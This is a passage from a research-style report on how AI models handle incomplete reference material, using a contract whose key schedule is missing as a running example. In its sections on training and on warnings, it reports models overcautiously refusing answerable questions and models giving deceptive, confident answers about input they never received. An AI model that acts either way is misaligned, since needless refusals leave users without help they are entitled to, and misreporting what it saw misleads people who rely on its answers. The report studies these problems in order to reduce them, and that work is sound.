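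*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a paper on a chatbot that answers students' policy questions, describes a model judge that received only the retrieved chunks. That is reasonable for checking whether an answer is grounded in what the chatbot had, but the judge also scored correctness. Its correctness scores averaged 1.44 out of 2, compared with 1.24 from human raters, while the groundedness averages nearly matched. The paper attributes the generous correctness scores to a general leniency in model judges. Missing evidence could be another reason, since a judge can't detect that an answer omits information the judge never received.

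Faithfulness scores are also unreliable when a model declines to answer. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) points out that a model that refuses every question scores 100%, because it makes no unsupported statements. In Mohammadi's test, RAGAS did the opposite and counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. It gave less than full marks to all 20 answers that Mohammadi had labelled by hand, including the five without any errors. Because different software scores refusals differently, an evaluator should check it on a few examples first.

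### Grounded answers and complete answers

An answer is grounded if the source supports everything the answer states, and complete if it includes everything the question requires. In *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) scored the two separately for systems that answer questions about long conversations. They judged the answers against the original conversations, not just the passages each system had retrieved.

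For QEMem, the paper's own system, 77.7% of answers were fully grounded, and 73.2% were fully grounded and correct. So 4.5% of answers contained nothing unsupported but were still incorrect, for example because they left out items from a list. That share was 7–9% for the three rival systems.

SimpleMem, one of QEMem's rivals, had a higher share of fully grounded answers (82.3%), though the difference could be due to chance. But on the full test of 1,540 questions, SimpleMem was wrong 19% of the time and QEMem 9%, so a buyer who compared only groundedness might have chosen the less accurate system.

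Li and colleagues also traced many errors to missing evidence. With Claude Haiku 4.5, another rival, NEMORI, answered 90% of questions correctly when it retrieved all the evidence, 60% when it retrieved part, and 37% when it retrieved none.

Agents need a further check because they often work from their own notes. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (*AWM*, 2026) had a small model read pages of long documents, take notes and answer questions. They then gave only the notes to a second model and asked the same questions. When the first model had been given exactly the right pages, it answered 181 questions correctly, but the second model couldn't answer 77 of them (42.5%).

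An agent could similarly answer the question about data breaches correctly while it has Schedule 6 open, but leave the exception out of its notes and get a later question wrong. Checking that the notes are grounded won't reveal the omission. Zhou and colleagues explain that notes can be entirely accurate and still omit a necessary fact, or contain every necessary fact along with false ones.

### Whether a model can do the scoring

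People rarely have time to score thousands of answers, so evaluators often use another model as the judge. Giving the judge the whole file avoids the error with the retrieved chunks, but the judge may still miss what an answer leaves out.

In the clinical study, eight versions of a model judge received the full transcript of a consultation and scored a note with an error and the same note without it. Counting ties as half, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score 79–94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50–63% of the time when it was a missing fact. Guessing would give 50%. The judges ran with reasoning switched off, so the results may understate what current models can do.

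The judge did somewhat better when it had to list the facts in the transcript first and then check each one against the note. Even with the best single prompt of this kind, a judge that had to find the missing fact by itself caught only 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones.

Judges do much better when they receive a list of the individual facts an answer should contain. *PULSAR* (2026), a paper on searching business documents, gave its judge such a list for each question. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 with those of three experts, although the comparison covered only 15 questions. The list is easy to write for an edit test, because the tester planted the exception and knows what a complete answer must include. The judge only has to check whether the answer gives £4 million as the cap for a data breach.

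The judge's reliability also varies with the criterion, so a good result on one doesn't justify trusting it on another. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In *Healthier LLMs* (2026), a study of public health questions, kappa between the judge and the human reviewers was about 0.58 for completeness but nearly 0 for factual consistency. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, it was 0.40 for groundedness and 0.14 for correctness.

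The choice of judge can determine which system scores higher. In Mohammadi's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its own answers ten percentage points higher than those from Llama 3.1 8B. The difference disappeared when Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored the same answers. Haiku may have favoured its own writing, but it was also more lenient in general, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

A judge that is usually right can still give a misleading total. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about legislation, the judge had the official answers and agreed with human raters 88% of the time. Nearly all its mistakes were too strict, and it rejected 15% of the answers that the raters accepted. A judge this strict would report about 70 successes in the invented evaluation instead of 82, and the company might attribute the 12 false failures to the search. It is worth having a person check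 100 short answers, which takes an hour or two, before using a model to judge the next thousand.

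## What the model should say when it has seen only part of the file

A model that never received Schedule 6 can't report the exception, but it can still avoid giving the customer a false "yes". It can usefully tell the customer that Clause 14.2 sets a cap of one year's fees. It has no basis for adding that the cap covers this breach.

### A better answer about the cap

Suppose the software gave the model the first 110,000 tokens of the agreement, roughly pages 1–168 of 230, and a search of the rest returned nothing useful. An honest answer could be:

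> Clause 14.2 caps the supplier's total liability at one year's fees, £2 million, but I can't confirm that the cap applies to this data breach. I found no exception in pages 1–168, but I didn't have the schedules, and one of them could remove or raise the cap. Before you rely on the £2 million figure, I suggest searching pages 169–230 for "14.2" and "Data Breach", or I can check those pages if you send them.

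This answer tells the customer what the model found, which parts of the file it had, what could change the conclusion, and what to check next. The page range matters most because it reduces the number of pages left to check from 230 to 62. A general warning such as "this answer may be incomplete, please consult a lawyer" is true of every answer and gives the customer nothing specific to do.

"I found no exception there" is also more accurate than "there is no exception there", because models sometimes miss clauses in text they have. If the customer or the software requires a one-word answer, the choices should include "unconfirmed" as well as "yes" and "no".

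### What the model knows and what only the product knows

The model could write this answer only if it had the file's total page count (230) and the number of the last page it received (168). It can infer some gaps from the text, but the software around it has to report the others.

| What is missing | Can the model tell? | Can the product tell? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole file | Yes, if the question mentions a file | Yes |
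| Schedule 6, when clause 14.2 begins "Subject to Schedule 6" | Yes, from the cross-reference | Only if it checks cross-references |
| Everything after token 110,000 | Only from clues, such as a sentence that breaks off or a table of contents that lists more | Yes, including how much |
| All but 20 of the 375 chunks | It can tell that it has extracts, but not how many others exist | Yes |
| The text of a scanned page | Perhaps, from a jump in the clause numbers | Yes, if it counts the words on each page |
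| An amendment that the customer never uploaded | Only if the agreement mentions it | No |

Neither the model nor the product has information on whether the missing text contains an exception. But the product can give the model a notice of how much is missing, such as "Supply agreement, 230 pages. Pages 1–168 included. Pages 169–230 available by search only." The notice would take up a few dozen tokens out of 110,000.

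The software should write the notice after it has converted and cut the text, and base it on what is in the final request. A notice based on the upload alone could do harm. In Asadi and colleagues' tests, telling models that there was one attachment made them less likely to report that an image was missing.

The software needs to show the user the same information on the screen, because the model might leave it out, as GPT-5.2 often did when a prompt demanded a strict output format. The software can also keep the page ranges accurate when a long conversation forces it to condense earlier text.

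### A test with part of the material missing

Mohammadi's November 2026 pilot tested what models do when their reference material covers only part of a question. Each question had three parts. In one question, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score the course requires, and whether an average of 70% is enough. The model received notes on one, two or all three parts.

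The test used five questions, on UK immigration, studying abroad and software, with six versions of the notes for each. Each model answered all 30 cases five times. Mohammadi designed the partial notes to invite a wrong inference. For example, one set included the facts that visa applicants pay a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement, but not what the surcharge buys. The wrong inference is that the whole family then gets free healthcare.

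The models first received the notes without instructions on how to use them. In a second round, Mohammadi added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the notes and to point out any part the notes didn't cover. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers part by part.

| Result | Claude Haiku 4.5, no instruction | Claude Haiku 4.5, with instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, no instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, with instruction |
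|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made an unsupported claim about an uncovered part | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Answered a covered part but added an unsupported claim | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Failed to answer a covered part | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

Mohammadi's instruction worked very well, and it caused only the smaller model to withhold answers it could have given. Asadi and colleagues had earlier found that telling models to rely on the visual evidence made confident descriptions of missing images more common. Mohammadi's instruction also told the models what to do when something was missing, which may explain the difference.

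Most of the remaining errors overstated the notes. For example, one answer gave 6.5 as the required score, when the notes said only that most programmes require it. In a contract, the same kind of error could turn "liability is generally limited to one year's fees" into "liability is capped". Such errors are easy to overlook. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same answers, it found unsupported additions in 17% of Haiku's covered parts and 19% of Llama's, even with the instruction.

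The pilot is small. One person wrote all the cases, and neither model is among the strongest available. Haiku's 0% failure rate comes from only 25 cases with something missing, so by the rule of three, the true rate in similar cases could be as high as about 12%. The notes were also much shorter than a contract, and a model could more easily lose track of what it has been given in a longer text.

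### When the missing text leaves no trace

Mohammadi's questions mentioned the missing parts. When a student asks about a 70% average, the model can look for it in the notes and find that it isn't there. The customer's question has only one part, and clause 14.2 seems to cover it completely, so a model that follows the instruction perfectly could still answer, "Yes, at one year's fees."

A better-worded instruction can't make up for missing text. Suppose two agreements are identical up to token 110,000, but only one has an exception in its schedules. If the software cuts both at that point and no search returns the schedules, the model receives the same text for both. Whatever the instruction, the model is then equally likely to give any particular answer about either agreement, so it can answer "capped" for one and "not capped" for the other only by luck.

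If 30% of such agreements contain an exception, a plain "yes" is wrong 30% of the time and a plain "no" is wrong 70% of the time. The conditional answer is accurate for both kinds of agreement. An instruction can make a model give conditional answers, but it will then also give them for the 70% of agreements without an exception. Someone has to supply more of the agreement's text before the model can distinguish the two kinds.

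If the contents page is in the active context, it would help to instruct the model to list every schedule named there and state which ones are missing. A notice from the product would help even without the contents page, because it gives the model information it would otherwise lack. Mohammadi also cites a study by Setiawan (2026) in which small models followed an instruction to abstain when evidence was missing, but not reliably when the evidence was misleading. A model that sees clause 14.2 without Schedule 6 is closer to having misleading evidence than missing evidence.

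### Judging whether the text is enough

Some researchers have tried to add a separate step that checks whether the supplied text is sufficient before the model answers. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) looked inside the model for signs of whether the text was sufficient. They took 2,391 questions from public collections and replaced the names in the documents with invented ones, so that models couldn't answer from memory. Each question came with three sets of five documents. One set contained the answer, one didn't, and one contained two conflicting answers.

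The researchers then trained a simple classifier to identify the type of set from the model's internal activity just before it answered. Across 16 open models, the classifier was right 69–91% of the time. A classifier that used only the words of the question and documents was right 36% of the time, and guessing would be right a third of the time. The models' internal activity therefore seems to reflect whether the evidence is sufficient, even when their answers don't.

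Asking the models directly usually worked much worse than using the classifier. Many smaller models answered every question regardless of the instructions. OLMo 3.1 32B recognized 97% of the insufficient sets, on average across four prompts, but handled only 41% of the sufficient ones correctly, mostly because it refused too often. With the best prompt, gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model in the study, matched the classifier's 82%. Stronger reasoning models may therefore not need a classifier, which ordinary users couldn't run on a commercial model anyway.

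For the supply agreement, the main weakness is that the insufficient sets lacked the answer altogether. None contained a rule that looked complete but had an exception elsewhere, so a classifier trained this way might well label clause 14.2 "sufficient". Other schemes classify partial evidence differently. Mohammadi reports that Joren and colleagues (2025) count it as insufficient, while Zhang and Wu (2026) use five levels, including one for partial evidence that still allows an inference.

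Whether the model has seen enough of the file also depends on the question. Clause 14.2 is enough to answer "What is the general cap?" but not "Is liability for this breach capped?"

### Training models to admit missing input

OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking to admit such gaps by giving it tasks it couldn't complete and rewarding it for admitting this. Some were programming tasks with an obstacle it couldn't remove, such as missing network access. In others, OpenAI disabled the tools or made them return errors. In the tasks most similar to a missing contract, OpenAI deleted important content from the user's request.

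Confident answers about missing charts fell sharply after the training. But OpenAI's tests closely resembled the training tasks, and the rate rose again with GPT-5.2, so such gains can be lost. In programming, the rate of deceptive answers also fell, from 47% for o3 to 17% for GPT-5 Thinking.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer an explanation of why models need this training. A model learns by reducing its loss, a number that is high when it gives the correct answer a low probability. They show that the best possible model that ignores the image has only slightly more loss than the best possible model that uses it, if the question already makes the answer predictable:

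extra loss from ignoring the image = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H measures uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer A given only the question Q, and the second is what remains given the image V as well. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the image always shows which is right. If the wording makes one answer 95% likely, ignoring the image leaves an average of 0.29 bits of uncertainty per question. If both answers are equally likely, it leaves 1 bit. Training therefore gives a model much less reason to use the image in the first case.

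The formula would be the same for a clause in a contract, where the usual terms are easy to predict.

A second problem is that ordinary training examples come with the right image, so training never penalizes a model for answering confidently about a blank or unrelated one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model answers as if it had the kind of image that usually accompanies the question.

Their remedy has two stages. The first trains the part of the model that connects images to language, so that it matches each question with its own image instead of four others. The second, which they call support completion, shows the model each question four times, each time with a different image. The model has to answer when the image is the right one and decline when it is blank, a wrong image of the same general kind, or a wrong image of a different kind. They used 3,000 questions for training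 and tested the models on 1,000 others.

In all 15 training runs, covering ten open models, the rate of answering as if a blank or wrong image were the right one fell. It had been 45–88%, and afterwards it was 3–18%. The averages for four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B show where the errors remained:

| What the model received | Error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | Answered as if it were the right one | 73.9% | 0.4% |
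| Wrong image of a different kind | Answered as if it were the right one | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the same kind | Answered as if it were the right one | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image | Declined to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The last row shows a drawback of the improvement: the model also declined some questions that came with the right image. The share it declined ranged from 3.5% to 25% across the four runs, and was 44% in one run of another model. The error rates are probably somewhat too high, because the AI judge was stricter than human reviewers.

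Most of the improvement seems to come from the training examples with missing or wrong images. Training Qwen only on questions with the right image raised its error rate from 45% to 96%, and training it more generally to refuse unanswerable questions resulted in a rate of 77%. Adding examples with blank images eliminated errors on blank images but hardly helped with wrong ones. The first stage alone raised the error rate from 45% to 73%, so the results support the argument about missing training examples better than they support the proposed matching stage.

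A company that trains a model only on complete contracts could therefore be teaching it to answer every question. The training data would also need contracts with a schedule removed, paired with conditional answers, but these studies didn't test that. Such training could help only if the model had some clue that the schedule was missing. Otherwise, it would learn to give conditional answers about complete contracts too.

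Another approach is to give the model less to remember. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, trained small models on text with the names of people, places and organizations replaced by labels. On one set of search questions, accuracy with retrieved passages rose from 35.7% to 44.9%, and the share of questions the model declined rose from 11% to 19%. This would be less useful for contracts, because the usual terms aren't attached to names, so a model could still learn from such text that liability caps are often one year's fees.

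### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish documents on how they want their models to behave, and OpenAI's is the Model Spec. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version, which is organized around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model would violate this value if it falsely claimed to have reviewed the whole agreement, or if it answered with a confident "yes" when it knew the schedules were missing.

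OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that an August update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the October version also has a new section on supporting human oversight, which includes making the model's actions legible. In document review, a list of the pages the model opened would make its actions legible.

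An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives an example similar to the problem of strict output formats. A developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for a distance in miles. The model should explain that it can't answer in miles before giving the distance in kilometres, because changing the units without comment would mislead the user. By the same reasoning, a model that may answer only "yes" or "no" should say that neither answer is safe.

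In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest" and to avoid deceptive actions, and it includes honesty in its description of a "broadly ethical" model. These general principles apply to what a model says about its own work as much as to what it says about the contract.

Neither document is evidence of what a model did with a particular file. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec partly as a target and doesn't claim that the models already follow it perfectly.

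### The cost of too many warnings

A model could avoid almost every false "yes" by warning about missing text every time, but the warnings wouldn't help users tell when text was actually missing. ChatGPT already shows a general disclaimer that users should check important facts. It appears whether or not the model received Schedule 6, so seeing it doesn't change the odds that the schedule was missing.

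Unnecessary refusals can also outnumber useful ones. Suppose a company asks 1,000 questions, and the software has left out necessary text for 100 of them. If the model declines all 100, but also declines 14.8% of the other 900, as the trained Qwen model did with the right image, it refuses 133 questions that it could have answered. Only 43% of its refusals are justified. People who keep checking and finding nothing wrong will probably stop checking, even when Schedule 6 is missing.

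Users also dislike constant caution. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats", citing user feedback. That is a reasonable aim, but the warning about the schedules would be a necessary caveat, and training that discourages all caveats could remove it too.

The best way to reduce warnings is to read the missing text. If the model can open pages 169–230, or search them for "14.2", it should do so before answering. When it can't, a warning makes sense if the missing text could change the answer and a mistake would matter. A question about the supplier's registered address, which is on the first page, needs no comment on the schedules. But with a 30% chance of an exception and £7 million at stake, the expected loss from relying on the cap is £2.1 million, which easily justifies two extra sentences and a few minutes of the customer's time.
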